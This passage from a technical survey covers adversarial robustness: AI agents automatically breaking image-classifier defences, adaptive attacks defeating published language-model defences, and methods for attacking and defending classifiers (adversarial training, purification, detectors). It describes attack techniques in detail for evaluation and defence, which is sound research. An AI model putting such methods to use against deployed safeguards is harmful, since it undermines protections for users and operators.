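If adaptive attacks need an expert to read the code and form hypotheses, a capable AI agent might do that work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two sets of defences. The first came from exercises in a Google course on testing robustness, which implement published defences in short, clear programs, and the second was the code that researchers themselves had released.

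| Agent | Exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Several agents together | 87% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |

These figures come from the final version of the paper. Talluri, writing in 2026, still quotes the best scores from a March 2025 version: 75% for exercises and 21% for real defences.

That earlier version, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), describes the benchmark, which has 24 exercises and 51 real implementations. The researchers found the implementations by filtering more than 600,000 papers and then trying to run the code. An agent receives the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals. This standard is lenient to the attacker, since a network that falls from 90%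 to 44% counts as broken, although adversarial training often does no better.

Carlini and colleagues split the work into four steps and counted how many of the 51 real defences Claude Sonnet 3.7 completed at each:

| Step | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defended classifier on an image | 31 |
| Compute a gradient through it | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out a many-step attack | 11 |

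The agent got stuck on 20 defences at the first step and on nine more at the second. Real research code often alters images with ordinary Python operations that are hard to convert into a form that allows gradients. The agents also failed to break any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a Google software library, because they kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. Much of the gap between exercises and real defences therefore comes from untidy software rather than stronger protection.

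But some of the failures were in the attack itself. When a gradient existed but did not point in a useful direction, the agents never recognised and fixed the problem. Carlini and colleagues gave them published papers explaining how to break certain defences, but this helped little.

These models are now old, and agents have become much better at working with large, unfamiliar programs. There seem to be no published AutoAdvExBench scores for 2026 models. The researchers' public results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, stops at Sonnet 3.7. The nearest recent evidence concerns language models. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents wrote attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 published ones, and proposes such automated attacks as the minimum test for any defence. By 2025, the benchmark results had already weakened the claim, reasonable in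 2020, that nobody can automate adaptive attacks.

### Why language models are harder to test

The pattern of 2018 and 2020 has repeated with chatbots and other language models. In October 2025, researchers reported that twelve published defences for such models all failed under adaptive attacks, although most had looked strong in their developers' own tests. However, *AutoDojo* (2026) found that some defences that restrict the system around the model still gave protection under an adaptive attack.

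Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that testing is becoming harder as research moves from classifiers to language models. With an image classifier, the tester knows the right label, how much the image may be changed, and what quantity the attack should maximise. With a chatbot, an attack may succeed by producing "a harmful answer", which has no formal definition. Any text may be a valid attack, and text can't be changed in the small steps that gradient-based searches rely on. They report that people still found better attacks than automated searches did.

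Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, which can distort the result. Some judges count every answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is useless to the attacker. If a defence filters answers with a model similar to the judge, it can earn a nearly perfect score while missing the same harmful answers that the judge misses. A defence can also make a chatbot less useful. A chatbot that refuses every request would be scored as perfectly safe, and no single test set can measure how useful a defended chatbot remains for everything else. Companies also change their models without announcing it, so another group may be unable to repeat a test.

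Rando and colleagues discuss several replies. One is that researchers may find these problems harder because they now work on real security instead of a toy problem. Another is that preventing one kind of output, such as instructions for a bomb, might be easier than classifying every possible image correctly. They answer that a person can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, and that newer models may resist typical attacks better without resisting the worst ones.

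Rando and colleagues' argument about measurement is stronger than their argument about search. Better automated attacks, such as those in *Claudini*, can close part of the gap between human and automated attackers, but testers would still need a definition of harm. This difficulty is smaller for some tasks. As Rando and colleagues acknowledge, a tester can check directly whether an attack made an AI agent send an unauthorised email. For scientific progress, they recommend studying narrow problems with clear rules, and their main example is small image perturbations. But developers overestimated image defences for years even though the rules were clear.

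### How to read a robustness claim

A reader can judge most claims about image classifiers by looking for the following:

1. The claim names a norm, a budget and the attacker's access. "90% accurate with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, against an attacker who has the weights" is a claim that others can test. "Robust to adversarial examples" is not.
2. Clean accuracy appears beside robust accuracy, and both refer to the same images. Some papers leave out images that the classifier got wrong before the attack, which raises the robust figure.
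3. Someone attacked the complete, final defence, including any step that cleans or rounds the image. If the developers changed the defence after the test, the old result no longer applies.
4. At least one attack was designed for this defence. AutoAttack alone is usually enough for a standard adversarially trained network, but not for one with an unusual component.
5. More steps and restarts no longer lower the accuracy. A number of steps means little without evidence that the search had finished.
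6. Accuracy falls to zero as the budget grows. A curve over many budgets is more informative than a single figure.
7. Attacks without gradients do no better than attacks with them.
8. For a random defence, the attack averages over the random choices, and the report states how often an altered image has to fool the classifier to count as a success.
9. The same network without the new component appears in the comparison, under equally strong attacks.
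10. The code and weights are public, and people other than the developers have tried to break the defence. On RobustBench, the best known accuracy is the figure to use, even when the paper gives a higher one.

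## Training the classifier on adversarial examples

Adversarial training was the only approach that kept its claimed accuracy under Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's attacks in 2018, and most of the strongest classifiers on RobustBench still depend on it.

### The min-max objective

The objective of Mądry and colleagues is the minimax problem that makes adversarial training resemble GAN training:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} J(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

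The inner maximum is a fixed-budget attack on one image, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. If the inner maximum for an image is below 0.69, the true label keeps a probability above 50% under every permitted perturbation, so no attack within the budget can succeed. But nobody can compute the exact maximum for a large network. PGD finds a high loss that may not be the highest, so a low training loss doesn't prove that a network is robust.

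One training step for their CIFAR-10 network goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled images and move each one to a random point within 8 brightness levels of the original.
2. Freeze the weights and run PGD for 7 steps of 2 levels each.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using their true labels.
4. Backpropagate this loss to the weights, treating the perturbations as fixed, and update the weights.
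5. Discard the perturbations. PGD attacks the next batch using the new weights.

Mądry and colleagues don't restart PGD within a step, because each image gets a new random start every time it comes up again.

Step 4 ignores the fact that the best perturbation should change with the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this, because at an exact maximum, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient computed with the perturbation held fixed. The theorem's conditions don't quite hold for neural networks, whose loss has kinks, and PGD only approximates the maximum. Still, Mądry and colleagues found that in practice the loss on attacked images fell steadily.

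In the boundary-tilting example, the scores $a + 50b$ and $a$ both classify ordinary inputs correctly. For an example with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, both scores are 1, with a loss of 0.31. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 lowers $a$ to 0.9 and $b$ to −0.1. The first score falls to −4.1, with a loss of 4.12, while the second falls only to 0.9, with a loss of 0.34. The update on the attacked example reduces the weight of 50 on $b$, because doing so lowers the loss. Ordinary training on the original example would leave that weight unchanged, because $b$ is zero there.

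Adversarial training also needs larger networks. The boundary between two classes has to avoid the whole permitted region around each image, not just the image itself, so it needs a more complicated shape. When Mądry and colleagues tried adversarial training on small networks, some learned to give every image the same label, although the same networks learned normally from unaltered images. For their main CIFAR-10 results, they used a network ten times wider than the standard design.

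### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide an attacked classifier's errors into two kinds. Natural errors occur on images that it gets wrong even without an attack. Boundary errors occur on images that it gets right but that are close enough to its decision boundary for an attacker to change the answer within the budget. The robust error is the sum of the two.

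Their method, TRADES, has a separate term for each:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[J(\theta,x,y) + \beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} D\big(p(x+\delta),\,p(x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second measures how far an attacker can move the classifier's probabilities from those it gives the unaltered image, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this term. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes $D$ as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_k p_k(x+\delta)\ln\frac{p_k(x+\delta)}{p_k(x)}$. The divergence is zero if an attack leaves the probabilities unchanged, and 0.31 if it changes them from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40%.

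The second term doesn't use the true label, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images. When the classifier gets an image wrong, this term still rewards it for giving the same wrong answer on the perturbed copy. The divergence is at its minimum at the original image and has no gradient there, so PGD starts from a slightly noisy copy instead.

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on CIFAR-10 with different values of $\beta$ and attacked each version with 20 steps of PGD:

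| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As robustness increases, further gains require larger losses of clean accuracy. Going from 3 to 5 loses about two percentage points of clean accuracy for a one-point gain in robust accuracy. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, robust accuracy rose from 91.1% to 95.7% over the same range, and clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point.

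To show that accuracy and robustness can conflict, Zhang and colleagues invented a problem with a single input between 0 and 1, in which the correct label alternates along the line in stretches as wide as the budget. The most accurate classifier makes no errors on unaltered inputs, but an attacker can fool it on every input. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. The example depends on the true label changing within the budget, which the usual setup assumes never happens. It therefore shows what goes wrong when the budget is too large, but doesn't explain why robustness would reduce accuracy when the budget is too small to change the true label.

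### From 0% to 73.71%

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues hold the record on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, which they set in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). The table divides the test images as Zhang and colleagues suggest, using the clean accuracy and the best known robust accuracy from the April 2026 copy of RobustBench. WideResNet-70-16 is a network with 70 layers, each 16 times the standard width.

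| Network | Extra training images | Wrong without an attack | Wrong only under attack | Right under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 5.22% | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | None | 12.86% | 43.10% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, 2019 | None | 15.08% | 31.84% | 53.08% |
| WideResNet-70-16, 2020 | None | 14.71% | 28.15% | 57.14% |
| WideResNet-70-16, 2021 | 1 million synthetic | 11.46% | 24.34% | 64.20% |
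| WideResNet-70-16, 2023 | 50 million synthetic | 6.75% | 22.56% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 300 million synthetic | 6.32% | 19.97% | 73.71% |

TRADES reduced boundary errors at the price of more natural errors. Since then, both kinds have become rarer. (The TRADES entry used a slightly smaller budget, 7.9/255.)

Larger networks account for part of the progress. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) used the same 100 million synthetic images to train three networks. RobustBench lists a robust accuracy of 58.50% for one about the size of a ResNet-18, 63.38% for a WideResNet-28-10 and 66.10% for a WideResNet-70-16.

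Extra images seem to have helped even more. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and the three WideResNet-70-16 rows show a gain of 13.55 percentage points, although other details of the training also changed. This fits the statistical argument that robust accuracy needs more data than ordinary accuracy. Image quality matters too. A WideResNet-28-10 reached 67.31% with 20 million images from a newer diffusion model, almost four points more than the same architecture achieved with the 100 million older images.

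The record appears to have stood for two years. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July survey of the RobustBench entries, counts 98 defended networks in this table, none published after 2024. It lists MeanSparse as the most robust, at 75.28%, but this is its AutoAttack score, which a later attack lowered to 73.10%.

### A predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know how far more computation could take this method. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted a formula to the results:

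$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

Here $L$ is the test loss, which combines clean and attacked performance, $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but $E$ does not. Better synthetic images lower both $B$ and $E$.

With good images, the network and the training set should grow at nearly the same rate, according to the formula. 100 times as much computation calls for a network about 9 times as large and 11 times as many images. Earlier record holders had used networks that were too large for their training sets. With the same training computation as the previous record, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third as large and reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69%. Their 73.71% result took a larger network and more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. That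 is a few percent of the computation used to train Llama 7B, an early open language model, which is a lot for a classifier that sorts tiny pictures into ten classes.

The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data and perfect synthetic images. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors of the time.

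Bartoldson and colleagues then looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the team labelled the altered images and then the originals. On average, they labelled about 64% of the altered images correctly, and their accuracy on the originals was about 25 percentage points higher. If people would also label the other 7,371 altered images correctly, their average accuracy on all 10,000 would be 90.46%.

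The team classed 727 of the 2,629 images as invalid, meaning that too few of the raters (people and GPT-4) could identify the original object. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. An altered horse, for example, may really look like another animal. Attacks on a robust network seem to produce such images because the network relies on features closer to the ones people use, so the attacker has to change those features.

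For at least 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set, a budget of 8/255 is too large to guarantee that the label stays correct. Without the invalid images, the record network's robust accuracy is 79.49%.

The close match between the predicted ceiling and the human result is weaker evidence than it looks. The prediction extrapolates over about nine orders of magnitude in computation. The human figure comes from three people who knew the project, and it doesn't measure how people would do under an attack aimed at them, because AutoAttack designed the images to fool the network. The invalid images are better evidence that the ceiling is below 100% than that it is exactly 90%.

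### What robustness costs

The most obvious drawback is lower accuracy on clean images. Bunzel compared the 98 CIFAR-10 networks with the best standard classifier (99.5% accurate) and found an average gap of 12.0 percentage points. Part of this gap comes from the older architectures that robustness researchers use. The average gap is 7.6 points when each network is compared with a standard network of the same or a similar architecture. On ImageNet, where Bunzel found an exact architectural match for every network, it is 8.5 points.

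These averages include many weak or old defences. The record network's clean accuracy of 93.68% is only 1.1 points below that of RobustBench's standard network, but this comparison favours the record network, which was trained on 300 million extra images that the standard network didn't have.

Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose every attacker has the network's weights and all mistakes are equally bad. Mądry and colleagues' network makes fewer mistakes than RobustBench's standard one only if at least 15% of inputs are adversarial. For the record-holding network, the threshold is 1.5%, or 7% when compared with the best standard classifier.

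Some of the lost accuracy may be avoidable. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, studied training images that a ResNet-18 classifies correctly but can misclassify after a change of only 0.8/255. When they perturbed these images much less during training, robustness barely changed, and a suitable small perturbation improved clean accuracy. Doing the same to the other images greatly reduced robustness. They conclude that full-strength attacks on images near the decision boundary mostly add noise that makes the boundary needlessly complicated.

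With the usual ten-step attack, adversarial training also takes about nine times as much computation per iteration as ordinary training, according to Bartoldson and colleagues. Each iteration computes eleven gradients instead of one, but the ratio is lower than eleven, probably mostly because the attack steps don't need gradients for the weights.

Adversarial training also suffers from robust overfitting. Past a certain point, more training keeps raising robust accuracy on the training images but lowers it on new ones. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) recommends stopping early and keeping the weights that did best on held-out images. Its network is twice as wide as the TRADES network and scores slightly higher on RobustBench, at 53.42%. Another remedy is to average the weights over recent training steps. In a benchmark reported in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight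 Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026), averaging raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a PGD-trained ResNet-18 from 44.33% to 50.49%.

### Attacks outside the training budget

Adversarial training at 8/255 changes each input value by at most 0.031. An attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1 can change four values by 0.5 each, about sixteen times as much. Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2021), in *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, note that most defences suit only one type of perturbation and that training on several types at once takes much more computation. They propose a network that learns to generate suitable noise instead.

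Mądry and colleagues saw a limit of this kind on MNIST, where the accuracy of a network trained with a budget of 0.3 dropped sharply just beyond it. The same network seemed to resist $\ell_2$ changes as large as 4.5, but this result probably overstates its robustness. They admit that such changes could confuse a person, and they tested its $\ell_2$ resistance only with PGD, which may have missed many adversarial examples.

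Training on visible changes can also generalise poorly. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, laid semi-transparent geometric patterns over half of the ImageNet training pictures and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the result. The network then coped with patterns of other shapes, but not with patterns in new colours. Six people who tried a similar task were right more than 93% of the time, however strong the pattern. The researchers used ready-made patterns and didn't search for the worst one, so their method was closer to adding varied training pictures than to solving the min-max problem.

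They also tested 36 existing models against attacks without a norm limit. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a drop of 13.4 percentage points in the attack success rate, and a tenfold increase in training data with a drop of 3.2 points. Larger models also tended to have more training data, so the two figures partly reflect the same differences between models.

### When single-step training collapses

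The simplest way to speed up adversarial training is to replace PGD with one FGSM step. Mădry and colleagues found that when the perturbation budget is large, a network can learn to resist FGSM examples without becoming any more robust to PGD. Later methods that start from a random point often work well, but some runs fail suddenly, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting.

Pan describes a plain FGSM training run in which accuracy against a ten-step PGD attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch (one pass through the training set). The network still resisted the FGSM attack used in training, so the collapse did not show in the training loss.

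Pan repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD perturbations dropped from 0.82 to zero. This is a case of gradient masking: FGSM no longer pointed towards the adversarial examples, so the network was in effect training on harmless noise.

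Pan attributes the collapse to the weights drifting in a direction that hardly affects the training loss. To test this, Pan moved the weights in a straight line from an average of recent weights to the collapsed ones. Along the way, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while robustness fell by 69% to 77%. Since the loss barely changes in that direction, its gradient can't push the weights back.

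The averaged weights stayed robust throughout the collapse, so Pan proposes a safeguard that measures accuracy under PGD on 1,000 held-out images after each epoch and replaces the weights with their average if accuracy is more than 8 percentage points below its best value so far. In one run, this threshold led to a final AutoAttack accuracy of 50.61%, while a threshold of 10 points triggered the reset one epoch too late and led to 7.94%.

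Pan combined the safeguard with a single-step method that also penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%, almost the same as the 50.49% for PGD training with averaged weights. A training run took 1.05 hours instead of about two.

The evidence for the drift is more convincing than the evidence for the safeguard. Two of four runs collapsed without the safeguard and none of four collapsed with it, but three of the four protected runs never triggered a reset. Pan acknowledges that four successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%. The safeguard also doesn't work for plain FGSM training, because the average eventually drifts there too.

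### Training against a learned attacker

An attacker network could also supply the adversarial examples during training. The classifier changes after every batch, so the attacker has to keep learning too.

LAS-AT, by Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *LAS-AT*, is a cautious version of this idea. Its "strategy network" looks at an image and chooses PGD's step size, number of steps and budget for it, and PGD then computes the perturbation as usual. A number of steps has no gradient, so Jia and colleagues train the strategy network from rewards. In simplified notation, the reward is

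$$R = J(\theta, x_s, y) - c_1 J(\theta', x_{\text{PGD}}, y) - c_2 J(\theta', x, y)$$

where $x_s$ is the image attacked with the chosen settings and $\theta'$ are the classifier's weights after one update on it. The first term rewards a successful attack. The second rewards settings that leave the updated classifier better able to resist a standard ten-step PGD attack, $x_{\text{PGD}}$, and the third rewards good performance on the clean image. Jia and colleagues describe the two networks as competitors, but two of the three terms reward the strategy network for improving the classifier, which makes it partly a teacher.

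On RobustBench, a WideResNet-70-16 trained with LAS-AT and no extra images scores 57.61% under AutoAttack. The 2020 network of the same architecture, trained against PGD with fixed settings and also without extra images, scores 57.20% under AutoAttack. The difference is 0.41 percentage points, or 41 of the 10,000 test images. RobustBench lists the 2020 network at 57.14% because that figure includes an additional attack. Each score comes from a single trained network, and repeated PGD runs in Pan's benchmark typically varied by about 0.15 points. On the smaller WideResNet-34-10, LAS-AT scores 56.26%, lower than the 56.94% of Low Temperature Distillation, an earlier method that also used no extra data.

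The gain is small partly because PGD leaves little room for improvement. Mądry and colleagues found that separate runs on the same image reach very similar losses, so better settings probably can't raise the loss much. Pan's results support this, since a single-step attack trained a network about as robust as PGD did, as long as training didn't collapse. The shortage of data seems to be the larger obstacle. One million synthetic images raised the same architecture's score by about seven points.

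Other researchers use a network to produce the perturbation. Jang, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense via Learning to Generate Diverse Attacks*, use a generator that refines its perturbation repeatedly and takes random inputs, so it can attack the same image in different ways. Variety matters more here than in an ordinary attack because a classifier in training can learn to ignore a universal perturbation that would be useful against a frozen one. *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021) warns that a generator may overfit when it receives only the image or its gradient, and that training both networks on cross-entropy alone leads to weaker perturbations.

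Jang and colleagues' classifier has a robust accuracy of 34.95% on RobustBench, well below the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' network. But Jang and colleagues' classifier is a much smaller ResNet-20, and the table has no PGD-trained ResNet-20 to compare it with. In *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019) report that their learned attacker significantly outperforms existing adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but RobustBench doesn't list their network. A learned attacker could still save computation by replacing ten PGD steps with one pass through a network, although single-step training already saves much of that computation without a second network to train.

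## Cleaning inputs, detecting attacks and proving robustness

Adversarial training builds the protection into the classifier's weights, so it needs a long training run and works best against the kind of perturbation used in that run. A developer who already has a good classifier can instead keep its weights unchanged and clean each input before classifying it, or reject inputs that seem altered. Some researchers try to prove that no perturbation within a given distance of the input can change the classifier's answer.

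### Replacing an image with a generated one

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, start with a GAN trained on ordinary pictures. Its generator $G$ has learned to make pictures that resemble the training data, so it should be unable to reproduce an adversarial perturbation. The defence replaces each input $x$ with the closest picture the generator can make:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z\ \|G(z)-x\|_2^2$$

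In the main experiments, this takes three steps:

1. Pick ten random latent vectors.
2. From each one, take 200 gradient steps that bring $G(z)$ closer to the input. The generator's weights stay fixed.
3. Classify the closest picture found, $G(z^*)$, instead of the input.

With 25 gradient steps, one MNIST classifier labelled only 92.7% of clean digits correctly, because the copies were poor. Its accuracy rose to 99.6% with 1,600 steps. But on digits attacked through a surrogate, accuracy peaked at 93.3% with 400 steps and fell to 90.8% with 1,600, because a long search finds a picture that also matches part of the perturbation.

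Samangouei and colleagues also tested attackers who had the weights. One classifier was still 98.8% accurate under FGSM at a budget of 0.3 and 98.9% accurate under Carlini and Wagner's attack. They explained that an attacker would have to backpropagate through all 200 steps of the search, an example of gradient masking. BPDA avoids that computation, and Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017) reported in *The Robust Manifold Defense* that it lowered Defense-GAN's accuracy from a claimed 96% to 55%.

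Jalal and colleagues then broke the defence almost completely by finding adversarial examples among the pictures that the generator itself can make. The cleaning step has nothing to remove from such pictures. The team searched for a latent vector whose picture stayed within the budget of a real digit but received the wrong label, averaging the loss over small random noise. Their attack lowered accuracy to 3% at the budget used for the BPDA attack, and to 5% with the settings that Samangouei and colleagues had recommended.

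### Adding noise and removing it

Diffusion models produce better pictures than the GANs of 2018, and Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one to clean inputs. Their method, DiffPure, first mixes the input with random noise $\eta$:

$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\eta$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.9 and pixel values run from −1 to 1, as they usually do in diffusion models. The picture keeps 95% of its contrast, and each value gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.32, or about 40 brightness levels. A perturbation of 8 levels is small in comparison. The diffusion model then removes the noise gradually, in 100 steps for CIFAR-10, and the classifier labels the result.

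Nie and colleagues prove that added noise makes the distributions of clean and adversarial images more alike. The noise also destroys details that the classifier needs, and the diffusion model may restore them incorrectly. More noise therefore lowers clean accuracy steadily, while robust accuracy rises at first and then falls.

DiffPure had a clean accuracy of 89.0% on the CIFAR-10 test set and a robust accuracy of 70.6% on a sample of 512 test images at a budget of 8/255. The best network of the same architecture that was adversarially trained without extra data scored 65.2%. DiffPure's robustness also seemed to depend less on the kind of attack. With a ResNet-50, its accuracy was 70.0% under the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget and 70.9% under an $\ell_2$ budget of 1, while a ResNet-50 trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks scored 49.0% and 19.2%.

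### Wrong gradients and lucky draws

These results depended on how well the attacker could differentiate through 100 denoising steps. Backpropagation normally stores the intermediate results of every step, which takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards through the process and gives only an approximate gradient.

Gradient checkpointing gives the exact gradient while using little memory. The attacker stores the picture and the random noise at each step, then works backwards, recalculating one step at a time. Using exact gradients and many random draws, *ADBM* (2024) measured a robust accuracy of 45.83% for DiffPure. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, obtained almost the same figure, 45.69%. They also tested an older kind of purification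 that uses energy-based models, and its robust accuracy was only 7.84%.

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024; presented at NeurIPS 2025) found that earlier programs for computing exact gradients also contained errors. A common software library rounded the time values, so the backward calculation could run the denoiser at slightly different times from the forward one. Some attacks also averaged too few random draws. In a test with one purification per image, correct gradients lowered DiffPure's accuracy to 48.05%, from the 62.11% another group had reported.

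Testing a single purification was itself a mistake. DiffPure draws new noise every time, so a picture that gets the right label in the test may get a wrong one when an attacker submits it again. Wang, Fu and colleagues had already pointed out this risk in *DiffHammer* (2024).

The next table shows DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under different rules. Kassis and colleagues used a larger classifier than the others, so the rows aren't exactly comparable.

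| Test | Rule for counting an image as correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | One purification, approximate gradient | 70.64% |
| Du and colleagues | One purification | 45.69% |
| Du and colleagues | Average output of 50 purifications | 42.75% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Majority of 10 purifications | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | All 10 purifications | 17.19% |

The last rule is right for a spam filter, because a sender can keep trying. A majority vote is fairer for a system that can run ten purifications per image, and Kassis and colleagues recommend it for anyone using diffusion purification.

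Kassis and colleagues then defeated the majority vote as well. Ordinary attacks change neighbouring pixels in different directions, and the added noise easily hides these fine patterns. They instead optimised smooth changes that extend over many pixels, and limited them using a measure of how different two pictures look to people rather than a norm. Accuracy fell to at most 3.13% on CIFAR-10 and 0.39% on ImageNet. The changes can exceed 8/255, so these figures shouldn't be ranked with results at that budget. An adversarially trained classifier did no better, at 0.78%.

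The largest correction was for MimicDiffusion, a purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the denoising. The guidance is a gradient, so an attacker needs second derivatives, which standard software leaves out by default. The original attack therefore had almost no useful gradient, and MimicDiffusion's reported robust accuracy was 92.67%. After restoring the missing derivatives, Kassis and colleagues measured 25.78% under a majority vote over purified copies and 2.73% when every copy had to be classified correctly.

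Proper tests take so much computation that researchers use few images. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports that a successful attack on a diffusion purifier processes 16 images a day on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that rate, the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take 625 days. Kassis and colleagues used 256 images, so a measured accuracy of 40% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, which is far too small to explain the drop from 70.64%.

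Researchers still propose new purifiers. *AMRM-Pure* (July 2026) says that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defences and that PGD averaged over random draws is a more effective attack. But it uses AutoAttack, with full gradients, so that its results can be compared with those of adversarial training.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026) tests purifiers on images of web pages that an AI agent has to act on. The attack differentiates through nearly every step of the defences, but it may still be too weak. Running it for longer lowered one purifier's accuracy by another 15 percentage points. Two purifiers also kept accuracies of 30% and 35% at a budget of 128/255, which is large enough to turn any page plain grey. An agent shown a grey page can only guess, so unless guessing is as accurate as that, the attack missed adversarial examples.

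### Detecting an attack

A detector only has to recognize that a picture has been altered, not work out what it shows. Defense-GAN includes a simple detector that measures how far the input is from the closest picture the generator can make. If the distance is large, the input probably doesn't resemble the training data, and the system can reject it. Samangouei and colleagues found that this worked well for large FGSM perturbations and less well for small ones. The adversarial digits of Jalal and colleagues should pass this test easily, since they come from the generator, which can reproduce them almost exactly.

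In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner had already defeated ten published detectors by changing the attack's loss function. When the detector is a neural network, the attacker can combine it with the classifier into one larger classifier that has "adversarial" as an extra label. For handwritten digits, the combined classifier has eleven labels, and an ordinary targeted attack towards one of the nine wrong digits also avoids the "adversarial" label. The ten detectors relied on properties of earlier adversarial examples that new ones need not have.

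Tramèr gave a more general argument in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021). Take a classifier with a detector, and say that it handles an image safely at distance $\epsilon$ if two conditions hold. It accepts the original image and labels it correctly, and it either rejects or correctly labels every altered copy within $\epsilon$. From this system, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects anything:

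1. Given an input $x'$, search every picture within $\epsilon/2$ of it for one that the detector accepts.
2. Return the label of that picture.

Suppose an attacker made $x'$ by moving an original image $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$. The search must find an image, because $x$ itself is within $\epsilon/2$ of $x'$ and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most $\epsilon/2$ from $x'$, so it is at most $\epsilon$ from $x$. The system labels every accepted image in that region correctly, so the new classifier's answer is right.

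Nobody could run this classifier on real images, because the search covers far too many pictures, but it is useful for checking published claims. If a detector handled 85% of CIFAR-10 images safely at 16/255, there would also be a classifier, however slow, with a robust accuracy of 85% at 8/255. The record for adversarial training is 73.71%. Tramèr found that most of the detectors he examined implied similar improvements, which their developers had not claimed and which were probably not real. The argument doesn't rule out good detectors, since a slow but robust classifier may well exist.

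Some recent detectors use the attacker's methods. An attack that looks for the smallest perturbation leaves the image just across the decision boundary, so another small change is likely to alter the label again. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) describes detectors that attack every input and measure how many steps or how large a change it takes to alter the label. An unusually low value suggests that someone has already attacked the input.

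Morimoto and colleagues add a way to recover the original label of an input that a detector has flagged. Rejecting an altered stop sign isn't enough for a self-driving car, because the car still has to stop. Their method pushes the input away from its current label until the label changes, then returns the new one. They tested it on images and speech against up to seven attacks and report more consistent results than earlier methods. They acknowledge that it works less well on examples far from the decision boundary, which black-box attacks often produce, and on targeted attacks towards a label to which the classifier originally gave a low probability.

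Those exceptions are serious because an attacker can produce them deliberately. If the attacker uses the whole budget, as Biggio and colleagues recommended, the adversarial example can be as hard to change as an ordinary image, so the number of steps no longer distinguishes the two.

False alarms are another problem. If one input in 1,000 is adversarial and a detector wrongly rejects 5% of ordinary inputs, it raises about 50 false alarms for every attack it could catch.

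### A guarantee from random noise

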